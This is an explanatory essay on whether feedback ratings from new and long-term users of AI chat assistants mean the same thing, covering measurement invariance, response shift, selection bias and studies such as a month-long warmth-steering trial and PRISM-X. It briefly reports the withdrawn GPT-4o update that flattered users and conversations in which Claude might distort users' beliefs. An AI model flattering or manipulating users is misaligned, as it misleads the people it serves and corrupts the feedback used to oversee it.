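# Whether preference ratings mean the same thing from new and long-term users of an AI system

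## What a preference rating is taken to measure

Preference ratings are people's judgements of an AI system's responses, such as a score, a thumbs up or a choice between two answers. Developers of chat assistants collect them from paid annotators and from users of a released product (deployment feedback), then train later versions to produce responses that would earn better ratings. Developers treat each rating as information about the response, but it also reflects the person who gave it, who may be using the product for the first time or may have used it every day for two years. Whether those two people's ratings measure the same thing is a question of measurement invariance, which psychologists and survey researchers have studied for decades to compare test scores and questionnaire answers across groups and over time.

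Tenure is the time since a user began using the system, and exposure is how much they have used it, counted in sessions or messages. Two people with a year's tenure can differ a hundredfold in exposure.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation concerns a related problem, the difference between what users like now and what they are glad of later. It does not address whether a thumbs up from a new user carries the same information as one from a long-term user.

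### Three forms of feedback

The simplest preference rating is a score for one response. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a typical five-point scale, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful response to 5 for one that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Other scales run from 0 to 100. A thumbs up or down takes less effort, and products usually place the buttons beside every response and make them optional.

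For a choice, the user sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some interfaces also allow a tie or let users indicate how strong their preference is, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. Choices are the standard training data, while scores are more often used as supplementary information.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the withdrawn update also used thumbs ratings in training, as an added reward signal, and that the company looks at thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices when it tests a new model on a small share of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Choices by trained annotators supply the main reward, and separate models predict what real users will do, such as whether they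 will give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

### From feedback to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer. Developers fit the model to human feedback, then train the chat system to write responses that it scores highly.

For choices, the usual link between the numbers and the feedback is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

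$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice, which here is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

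Reward models trained on thumbs and other one-click reactions make a yes/no prediction. The reward model in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) learned from a million responses by Meta's assistant, labelled 1 if the user had given a "love" reaction and 0 if not. A 0 can therefore mean that the user disliked the response, or liked it but didn't bother to react, which matters if users react less often the longer they use the system. For graded feedback, *WildReward* (2026) uses four ordered levels and ordinal regression, which learns their order without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The final score is the average of the levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

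None of these methods, as described, has a term for who gave the feedback or when. The reward models in Nie and colleagues' system take the character's instructions, the conversation so far and the response as input. The team balances its data by conversation length, partly to serve both people forming a first impression and heavy users, but length doesn't reliably indicate how long someone has used the system, because a new user can also have a long conversation.

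The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a preference score as a measure of whatever aspects of the response the raters were using, on the prompts and responses that happened to be in the sample, rather than as an absolute measure of worth. If people judge by different aspects in their first week than in their second year, the score blends the two in proportions that depend on who gave feedback.

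### The measurement equation

How good a user finds a response is a construct: something the rating is meant to measure and that nobody observes directly. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, represents a construct by a latent variable and treats the answer as an imperfect reflection of it:

answer = intercept + loading × latent variable + error

In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) write the same equation for each group but give each group its own intercepts and loadings, so that we can ask whether these differ between groups.

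A rating question might be, "How good was this response, from 0 to 100?" The latent variable is how good the user finds the response. It has no natural unit, so zero can stand for a middling response and 3 for a very good one. The intercept is the average answer when the latent variable is zero, say 50. The loading is how much the average answer changes when the latent variable rises by one unit, say 10 points. A response at 3 then gets 50 + 10 × 3 = 80 on average. Error covers everything else that affects a particular answer, such as a bad mood or a careless drag of the slider.

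These numbers are invented because the answer to a single question cannot determine an intercept, a loading and a latent value at once. This is why survey researchers normally ask several questions about the same construct.

### Eighty in week one, seventy in month twelve

Suppose a user, Ana, asks an assistant in her first week to explain a clause in her rental contract, and rates the response 80. In month twelve she asks about a similar clause, gets an equivalent response, as accurate and clear as the first, and rates it 70. A single ten-point gap could be error, so suppose it recurs over dozens of such pairs.

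She may value the response less. After a year she knows the basics of tenancy law, and an explanation that once helped her a great deal is now only mildly useful. The latent variable has fallen from 3 to 2, so her rating falls from 80 to 50 + 10 × 2 = 70. In this case the lower rating correctly reflects a change in how much she values the response, which the developer should want to know about.

Ana may also find the response just as good but use the scale more strictly. She has now seen some superb responses and keeps scores in the 80s for those, so her intercept has dropped to 40, and 40 + 10 × 3 = 70. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives a medical example in which a patient rates his pain 8 before treatment and 5 after. Looking back, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6, so the improvement shrinks from three points to one. With thumbs ratings, a stricter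 user gives a thumbs-up only to better responses. Valuing a response less and grading it more strictly are harder to separate in practice than in the equation. One sign is whether anything besides the rating has changed, such as whether Ana would still act on the explanation.

Ana's priorities may have changed instead. Suppose her overall judgement is a weighted average of warmth and accuracy, and the response gets 3.5 for warmth and 1.5 for accuracy. In week one she gives warmth three quarters of the weight, which makes 3 overall and a score of 80. By month twelve she gives accuracy three quarters of the weight, which makes 2 overall and a score of 70. A response with those strengths reversed would have risen from 70 to 80 over the same year, so her scores have not fallen for every response. Whether her preferences or the measurement changed depends on what the developer wants the rating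 to measure. If it is meant to measure whatever Ana likes best at the time, her preferences have changed. If it is meant to measure quality by a fixed set of criteria, it no longer does so in the same way.

Ana may also come to understand the question differently over time. In week one she may have called a response "good" because it impressed her, and in month twelve because the last response like it held up when she argued with her landlord. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one annotator reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each annotator can be consistent, so asking the same person twice will not reveal the difference. If Ana's reading has changed, her scores of 80 and 70 measure two different things, and the developer can learn very little by subtracting one from the other.

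Health researchers use the term "response shift" for changes in standards, priorities and understanding. The review *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* describes it as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. Ana is evaluating an AI response rather than herself, but the meaning of her ratings can change in the same way.

Ana may also be rating something else. The wording of the two explanations of the contract may match even though the system has changed. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, and Meta publicly deployed eight successive versions of its chat characters after July 2024. Someone who has used one of these systems for a year has therefore used several models under one name.

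Memory complicates this further because it makes the system differ from user to user. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists personalisation and memory among the properties that set chatbots apart from earlier technologies. If the month-twelve response opens by recalling Ana's quarrel with her landlord in the spring, she is rating that recollection along with the legal explanation. Her 70 may reflect irritation at the recollection, even if her standards and her reading of the question haven't changed.

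Several of these explanations can apply at once, and some of their effects can cancel out. A user who has grown stricter while the model has improved may give a rating of 80 in both periods.

### When the comparison is between groups

Developers will often have no comparable week-one scores for the people they want to study. They can instead take one month's ratings and compare newcomers with people who joined a year earlier. If everyone is using the same model version that month, updates can't explain a gap between the groups, though differences in memory can. But the gap may also exist because the people who stayed were different from the start. That can't explain a change in Ana's ratings, because they come from the same person at two times.

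In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 50 easy-going users rate a certain response 80 and 50 exacting users rate it 65, for an average of 72.5. A year later, 10 of the easy-going users and 40 of the exacting ones remain. If none of them has changed in any way, their average is 68. A chart of rating against tenure would show a decline of 4.5 points that comes entirely from who left.

This kind of selection does not always distort the measurement. The measurement stays intact if selection operates only through the latent variable, an idea that Leitgöb and colleagues trace to early work in factor analysis. If the exacting users gave a 65 because the response was worth less to them, their rating would be fair and comparable with the others' 80. But if they were only more reluctant to give high numbers, the two groups would have had different intercepts from the first day, and the loss of the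 easy-going users would make that difference look like an effect of tenure.

### Same value, same answers

Measurement invariance means that people for whom a response has the same value give the same distribution of answers to the question, whichever group they belong to and whenever they answer. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, require that the link between the answers and the latent variable not depend on group or occasion. The standard illustration comes from school tests. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* uses a mathematics word problem, which may be easier for girls than for equally able boys if the girls read better. The answers then depend on reading ability as well as mathematical ability, so comparing the two groups on that problem gives a biased result.

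Under perfect invariance, long-term users can still rate a response ten points lower than new users, provided that they value it correspondingly less. Equal scores are not evidence of invariance. If each unit of latent value adds 10 points, a new user with an intercept of 50 and a latent value of 2 gives a rating of 70, and so does a long-term user with an intercept of 40 and a latent value of 3. Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, and comparing averages requires one of the more demanding ones.

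The property must hold before ratings are averaged, because averaging cannot create it. Suppose newcomers rate response A at 75 and veterans rate response B at 70, with the same intercepts of 50 for newcomers and 40 for veterans, and a loading of 10 for both. A is rated five points higher, but the latent values are 2.5 for A and 3 for B, so veterans valued B more than newcomers valued A. Collecting a million ratings of each would nearly eliminate the random error but leave the ten-point difference in intercepts unchanged, so the developer would be very confident in the wrong order.

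Choices between two responses avoid part of this problem. When one person judges both, a stricter standard lowers both scores by the same amount, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, but a change in priorities does not cancel. If we treat Ana's overall values for the responses as Bradley–Terry scores, she picks the warm response over the accurate one with probability 0.73 in week one and 0.27 in month twelve. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of her choices from the two periods would score the responses as equally good, which was not her view at either time.

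## How ratings change as people keep using an AI system

A user's ratings could fall over time because they value the responses less, grade them more strictly, have new priorities, interpret the question differently or are using a system that has changed. A study can distinguish these explanations only if it holds some of these factors constant. One large experiment randomly assigned participants to different versions of a model and kept each version unchanged for a month.

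### Four weeks with a warm or a cool model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers made it warmer or cooler with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. At the warm end, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship, while at the cool end it was formal and distant. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of five settings, with the unsteered model in the middle, and kept that setting throughout. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal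 matters or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated the model on three sliders from 0 to 100: dislike to like, boring to engaging, and unhelpful to helpful. They rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or 3.2 points over the month, and ratings of the cool models rose by 0.19 points per session, or 3.6 points. Slightly more than half of the convergence therefore came from the rise in the cool models' ratings. On helpfulness, the warm and cool models differed by only 0.2 points on average, and the researchers detected no change in that difference over time.

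Kirk and colleagues interpret this as habituation, in which people enjoy a charming chatbot less as they get used to it but find it just as useful. On this interpretation, the latent variable in the measurement equation changed, and the ratings correctly tracked it. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences developers train on overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. The warm models still had higher ratings in the last week, so a developer would choose them over cool ones from either the first or the last week's ratings, but with much less confidence from the last week's.

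The design rules out several other explanations. The model was not updated during the month. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the settings, so it is unlikely to explain the change. Memory did not affect the three ratings, although participants clearly noticed it. Ratings of the warm and cool models did not fall together, as they would have if people had become tired of the study or stricter with the sliders.

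The trial can't separate habituation from a change in how people used the scale. In the first session, participants could only judge how engaging their model was by comparing it with other chatbots and people they had talked to. By the last week, they had talked to the model more than fifteen times and may have been comparing each conversation with their earlier ones with it. They would then rate a typical conversation nearer the middle of the slider, so ratings would fall for warm models and rise for cool ones.

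The real difference in value could stay at 11 points all month while people's standard moves 62% of the way towards what their own model usually delivers. The gap in ratings would then shrink to 38% of 11, or about 4 points, which is what the trial found. In this case, what people value would not change, but the intercept would fall for users of the warm models and rise for users of the cool ones.

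The stable helpfulness ratings can't distinguish habituation from scale adaptation, because both predict that these ratings would stay flat. The warm and cool models were rated equally helpful at the start, so people who were adapting their scale had no difference to reduce. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless take the stable ratings as evidence that people got used to the models' charm in particular.

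People initially rated personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. If the decline was linear, the lead disappeared around the thirteenth session, and personal conversations finished 1.6 points behind. People also rated personal conversations an average of 4.3 points less helpful than political ones over the month. That gap widened by 0.28 points per session, which implies that it grew from about 1.7 points at the start to 7 at the end. If people had merely adapted their scale to the kind of conversation they were having, the gaps would have closed rather than reversed or widened.

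So something besides scale adaptation affected both the topic comparison and helpfulness. Talking with a chatbot about their own problems may have become less useful to people over the month. They also chose each day's topic from a menu of 25, and may have started with the ones that mattered most to them. If either happened, the later conversations really were less valuable, and the lower ratings were accurate. People may still have adapted their scale to the warmth of their model as well. The researchers could have tested this by asking everyone to rate the same few conversations, from both warm and cool models, at the start and end of the month.

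### Sadder to stop, but less engaged

Each Friday, participants also answered questions about attachment. Agreement with "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" rose by 1.9 points per week across all settings, and faster with warmer models. Over the same month, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points per week. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting diverging from liking, a pattern psychologists know from addiction.

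The rise in reported sadness is further evidence against the idea that people became stricter raters overall, because people reluctant to give high numbers would have given lower sadness ratings too. It is weaker evidence against scale adaptation on the engagingness question, because people can rate a model's engagingness relative to how engaging it usually is, whereas they rate sadness by reporting their own feelings.

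Answers to the sadness question are not strictly comparable from week to week. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" referred to a break for the weekend, but in the fourth it referred to the end of participants' access to the model. Most of the increase in reported sadness came in that final week.

Participants' behaviour gives some support to the idea that attachment grew. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model rather than leave at once. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people in a companion study who had talked to the model only once, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but the warm settings as a group did not differ detectably from the cool ones. The weekly questions give stronger evidence about warmth, because the researchers assigned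 the models at random. Averaged over the month, people with warm models reported 6 points more sadness at stopping than people with cool ones, and felt 10 points better understood.

People also varied a good deal around these averages. When the researchers classified participants by the direction of their individual trends, 59% came to like their model more over the month, and 23% came to like it less while feeling sadder about stopping. These categories ignore the size of each trend, and many trends were probably close to zero. Still, a developer who subtracted one fixed amount from every newcomer's rating would adjust many people's ratings in the wrong direction.

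The trial covers only the first month with a model, and its participants talked to the model because they were paid to, while a user of two years has chosen to keep coming back.

### The same people two years later

PRISM is a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted an AI to behave and then rated responses from 21 models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited them back in September 2025, about 22 months later, and 530 took part. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of them who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. Three quarters used them more often than before.

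People's stated preferences hardly seemed to change. The researchers showed each person their own statement from 2023, usually a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and 488 of the 530 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is the best evidence here that people's priorities stay the same after a large increase in use, but the method made agreement likely, because people like to appear consistent and it is easier to approve an old answer than to think of a new one. Asking them to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a stricter test.

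The participants could then edit their statement, and 248 did. Only 42 people had not agreed with the old version, so at least 206 changed their statement after saying it still held. Most edits were small, averaging 121 characters, and some only tidied the wording. In others, participants added exceptions to a rule, asked for sources or set limits on the AI's role.

Kirk and colleagues also used a language model to sort the topics in the statements into 20 groups and compared 2023 with 2025. Only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. But participants produced their 2025 statements by editing their 2023 ones, and more than half changed nothing, so the comparison for them was between identical texts.

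Even if a participant's statement stayed the same, the meaning of their ratings could have changed. Ana might write "be accurate and get to the point" in both years but have become a stricter grader, or have come to mean something different by "accurate". In 2025 the participants used the same kind of slider as in 2023, from "Terrible" to "Perfect", but they rated new conversations with four other models. A difference between the two years' averages could therefore come from changes in the raters, the responses, or both. One indirect sign of continuity is that models trained on the 2023 ratings beat an otherwise identical model in 2025.

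The 530 who returned may also differ from the 970 who did not. They were somewhat older, with 26% aged 55 or over, compared with 20% of the original group. A difference in how they rated would matter more. If those who returned already rated more generously in 2023, for example, their later ratings would be a poor guide to what the others would have given after two years of use. Researchers can check this because PRISM contains every participant's 2023 ratings.

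### Rating the same response again

In the month-long trial and in PRISM-X, people rated different conversations at different times. When a person rates the same response twice, any change in the rating must come from the person or from what they have learned about the response.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected repeat ratings from eight people over two weeks. A browser extension prompted participants to rate their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on five-point scales, then to rate them again when they opened an email on a similar topic, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. The extension captured 182 conversations, mostly about homework, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

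| Quality rated | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | .083 |

Most revisions were unfavourable, including those for harmfulness, where a higher rating is worse. But the p-values are surprisingly large for such lopsided counts. If the conversations were independent, 29 lowered ratings and none raised would be overwhelming evidence of a decline. The researchers seem to have treated each participant as one observation, because this test gives a p-value of .068 when four people all move in the same direction. That approach is sensible, but it leaves at most eight observations. Only the p-value for trust is below the usual threshold of .05, and one result of .045 among five tests is weak evidence.

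The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. She lowered her rating because she knew more about the response, so the second rating was the better measure of its value. Another participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the model praised her, and she became more sceptical of its approval. In her case, the study had helped change her standard. Trust ratings could fall for either reason, and the counts alone do not show which.

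The procedure may also have encouraged people to revise their ratings. The follow-up screen showed them the original conversation and asked them to assess it again in light of what had happened since. An email triggered this screen if it matched the conversation's topic and shared enough words with it. As Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge, such an email did not necessarily mean that anyone had acted on the advice.

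Long-term users have had much more than two days to accumulate experiences like these. Someone who has repeated a chatbot's mistake in front of colleagues may become slower to trust fluent answers. If so, a long-term user's immediate rating would resemble the rating a newcomer would give after checking the answer. Researchers could test this by comparing how much new and long-term users revise their ratings after checking. Similar revisions in both groups would count against the idea.

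In ordinary use, people rarely rate the same response a second time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025, points out that people may act on AI guidance, regret it and never return to the conversation to say so. Any thumbs up they gave at the time then stays in the data.

### The noise that a change must exceed

People also give different ratings to nearly the same thing for no apparent reason. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found (about 20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale.

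That figure probably overstates the noise. The responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs, so the person may have been rating a real difference in the other 71. The published average gap of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs is also hard to reconcile with four fifths of those pairs differing by less than 15 points.

In 44 cases, the same person rated an identical response from the same model more than once, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The cases therefore show how inconsistent people can be, but estimating how often this happens would also require the identical repeats that people scored similarly.

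*PRISM-X* gives a rough idea of how inconsistent people's ratings ordinarily are. Participants talked to four models, then both scored and ranked them. The model they scored highest was also their first choice in 68.8% of trials, so in nearly a third of trials the favourite depended on how the researchers asked.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate responses taken from PRISM, either as text or as speech. For text, the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.24, so about a quarter of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses, and the rest came from differences between raters and from chance. The intraclass correlation was 0.74 when scores were averaged across about nine people.

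Broukhim and colleagues also found no trend in ratings as people worked through 20 pairs of responses in one sitting, although they got faster. Practice with a slider does not seem to shift scores by itself, at least within an hour, so it is a little less likely that practice caused the changes in the month-long trial. But these raters read or heard other people's conversations and had no single model to get used to.

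How many ratings would it take to detect a change in one user? Ghafouri and colleagues put the standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores at roughly 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of d points at the usual 5% significance level, we need about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 15}{d}\right)^2$$

pairs of equivalent responses, one rated early and one late. For Ana's ten-point fall, that is 18 pairs. For a change of 3 points, about the size of the fall for the warm models, it is 196. The month-long trial could detect so small a change only because it had about 37,500 ratings on each question. A developer can do the same for large groups of users, but has little hope of measuring a small shift in most individuals.

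Noise can also make groups with the same standards rate differently. Suppose newcomers and long-term users agree that a response deserves 95, but one newcomer in ten moves the slider without thinking, and these careless ratings average 50. The newcomers' mean is then 90.5. Because the scale stops at 100, careless ratings of an excellent response pull the average down.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than more consistent ones. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Raters' demographics, politics and psychology did little to predict who would be inconsistent. The researchers did not study how long raters had used AI systems, so whether ratings become more or less noisy with use remains open.

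Ghafouri and colleagues argue that keeping only consistent raters cannot eliminate differences in how raters interpret the question. They describe four consistency checks: repeating an item, rewording it, reversing the order of the options and asking several questions about the same value. Someone who consistently interprets "helpful" in an unusual way can pass all four. To detect such a difference, the researchers recommend interviewing people about how they understand the question or statistically comparing how different groups answer the same items.

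The same limitation applies over time. Ana could rate 20 responses twice in her first week with near-perfect agreement, and do so again in month twelve, even if the meaning of her scores had changed completely in between. Having her rate the same responses at the start and end of the year would probably show that something had changed, but not what. In Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme, low agreement over time suggests that a person had no real opinion in the first place. For someone who has used a system for a year, it could equally mean that they held a different firm opinion each time.

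### Older evidence from films and beer

Researchers who build recommendation systems ran into these problems long before chatbots. Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009) analysed more than 100 million film ratings that Netflix released for a public competition. In early 2004, the average rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Someone comparing users' first ratings from 2003 with their later ones from 2005 might have concluded that people become more generous with experience, even though ratings had risen across the whole site.

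Koren's model of film ratings gave each user a baseline that could drift over time. He suggested that someone who once gave an average film four stars might later give it three, because their use of the scale had drifted or because another member of the household was now using the account. A change in this baseline moves all of a user's ratings together. The model also let users' tastes change, which affects some films more than others. It can therefore separate shifts that affect all films equally from those that don't, but it cannot distinguish someone who has come to enjoy all films less from someone who has become a stricter grader.

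Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec's *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (2013) used about 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films to study how tastes develop with experience. Their model inferred each reviewer's level of experience from the ratings themselves, and allowed that level to rise but not fall. It predicted ratings better when people could progress at their own pace than when everyone followed the same schedule, which is a reason to record how much people have used a system as well as how long ago they started. Experienced beer reviewers tended to rate strong ales higher than beginners did, and lagers lower. Stricter grading would have lowered both, so the reviewers' priorities must have changed.

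This comparison of beginners and experts was possible because a beer stays much the same for years, so both groups can review the same one. To make a similar comparison, the developer of an AI assistant has to save old responses and show them to users again.

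## Collecting ratings that can be compared

A developer can show the same saved responses to new and long-term users and compare their ratings. Ordinary product logs almost never allow this comparison. A log may record each rating's date, the model version and the user's joining date, but users write their own prompts, so two people rarely rate the same response. Users also can't easily rate the same response twice. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found that ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it through the feedback buttons. They could enter the prompt again, but the model would probably write a different response.

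Logs also tend to contain only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per response, whereas most tests of measurement invariance need answers to several questions. They contain no current ratings from people who have stopped using the system, and none from people who never use the rating buttons.

### Tenure, joining date and calendar date

Even a complete log would leave one problem unsolved, which comes from the definition of tenure:

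tenure = rating date − joining date

A user's tenure is the time between the date they joined and the date they give a rating, so someone who joined in January 2026 and gives a rating in January 2027 has a tenure of one year. But tenure, join date, and rating date could each affect ratings. People may change with use, early joiners may differ from late ones, and the model or the news about AI may change from month to month.

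Suppose a developer updates its model in July 2026 and has these average ratings from two joining cohorts:

| Joined | Rated in January 2026 | Rated in January 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2025 | 70 | 71 |
| January 2026 | 74 | 75 |

At least three explanations fit all four averages exactly:

| Assumption | Effect of each year of tenure | Effect of joining a year later | Effect of the update |
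|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The cohorts are alike | −4 | 0 | +5 |
| Tenure has no effect | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| The update has no effect | +1 | +5 | 0 |

On the first line, long use lowers ratings and a much better model offsets most of the fall. On the last, long use raises ratings slightly and the update has no effect. In general, we can add any number *k* to the tenure and joining-date effects and subtract it from the calendar effect without changing any predicted rating. As long as the effects are linear, adding more users or cohorts would not separate them.

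The cause of a sudden change is easier to identify. If ratings jump overnight when the new model arrives, tenure can't be the reason, because everyone's tenure has grown by only a day. But other things often change at about the same time as the model. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts around model releases, gives two examples. Anthropic announced weekly usage limits about two weeks before it released Claude 4.1 and introduced them about three weeks after the release. The 104 days around the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro included a change of model checkpoint, Google's developer conference and a new policy for free users.

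*Who's in Charge?* faced the same difficulty with more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but so may a change in who was giving feedback, or users growing more comfortable confiding in Claude. The rise took several months, which suggests that the releases were not the whole cause, but the study could not determine how much each factor contributed.

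A developer can remove one of the three unknowns by assigning joining dates at random, for instance by admitting people from a waiting list in random order. The cohorts are then alike on average, apart from any effects of what people do while they wait. In the example, only the first line of the table would remain. Most products are open to everyone, so their developers need some other reason to believe the cohorts are similar.

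### Who is missing from the ratings

People who leave a product probably differ from those who stay. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) scored the sentiment of prompts from 372 users of a coding assistant at Google. Users who wrote more negatively over four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, but the sample left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests in nine weeks, so it missed many of the people who tried the assistant and quickly gave up.

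The simplest protection is to compare long-term users' current ratings with their own first ratings rather than with those of today's newcomers. In the earlier example of 100 newcomers, the 50 who stayed had averaged 68 from the start, so this comparison removes the apparent decline. The developer must have collected comparable ratings at the start, and the comparison can't show how the ratings of users who left would have changed.

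The developer has to ask people who stopped using the system how they would rate it. Suppose it reaches 70% of the original group, including some who left, and the other 30% would have rated 10 points lower on average. The average it collects is then 3 points too high for the whole group. Repeating this calculation for several plausible gaps shows whether the missing ratings could overturn a result.

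Many people who stay never give feedback either. In Nam and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs rating on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings. Among the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, the most common reason, at 34.6%, was that they did not know they could. Newcomers are presumably less likely to have noticed the buttons, so those whose ratings appear in a log would be unusually observant. However, Cooper and Zafiroglu deliberately recruited people who had given feedback, so their survey can't show how common giving feedback is.

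Users' reasons for giving feedback can also change. *Who's in Charge?* points out that as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to report, so a larger share of the feedback comes from other kinds of conversation. Users who are satisfied overall may still complain. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes two product surveys in which many highly satisfied customers left negative comments, probably hoping the company would fix something.

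That team adjusts for self-selection by raking, which reweights respondents until they match the user population on several known characteristics. If daily users are 20% of all users but 60% of those giving feedback, each daily user who responds gets a weight of one third and every other respondent gets a weight of two. This corrects the proportion of daily users, but not any difference between daily users who give feedback and those who don't.

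A Heckman selection model tries to adjust for unmeasured differences as well. One equation predicts who provides data, and a second predicts the outcome among those who did, with an extra term for selection. In the simplest case, the average rating in the log is

$$\text{average in the log} = \text{average for all users} + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of people who give ratings, φ is the height of the normal curve at z, σ is the standard deviation of ratings, and ρ is the correlation between people's inclination to give ratings and the ratings they would give. With σ = 22 and ρ = 0.2, the average logged rating is 10.7 points too high if 2% of people give ratings, and 7.7 points too high if 10% do. If 2% of newcomers and 10% of long-term users give ratings, long-term users will appear to rate 3 points lower even if the two groups agree completely.

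*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a *Nature Human Behaviour* study of Character.AI users, applied such a model to 237 people who had donated their chat histories. People who had used chatbots for longer were more likely to donate (p = .003), as were people who disclosed more about themselves. The selection equation included tenure, gender, age and relationship status but left out self-disclosure, well-being and intensity of use, although all three predicted donation in the fuller regression. Tenure was no longer a clear predictor in the selection equation (p = .092). The supplement also describes donors as more intense users in its text but as less intense users in its results table. The adjustment is better than treating donors as typical, but I would not rely on it to recover a difference of a few points.

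Such models are more dependable when some factor affects whether people take part but not what they think of the responses. A developer can create one by randomly offering some users £2 to rate responses and others £5. If many more people take part for £5 but the average rating hardly changes, selection is probably a small problem.

### What they are rating

New and long-term users also bring different tasks. In its March 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, using conversations from one week in February. The longer-term users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Personal conversations made up 38% of use among people who had joined a year before and 44% among the newest users. The tasks whose users had been signed up longest, on average, included managing code versions,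 revising manuscripts and raising money for startups, while those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and choosing party food.

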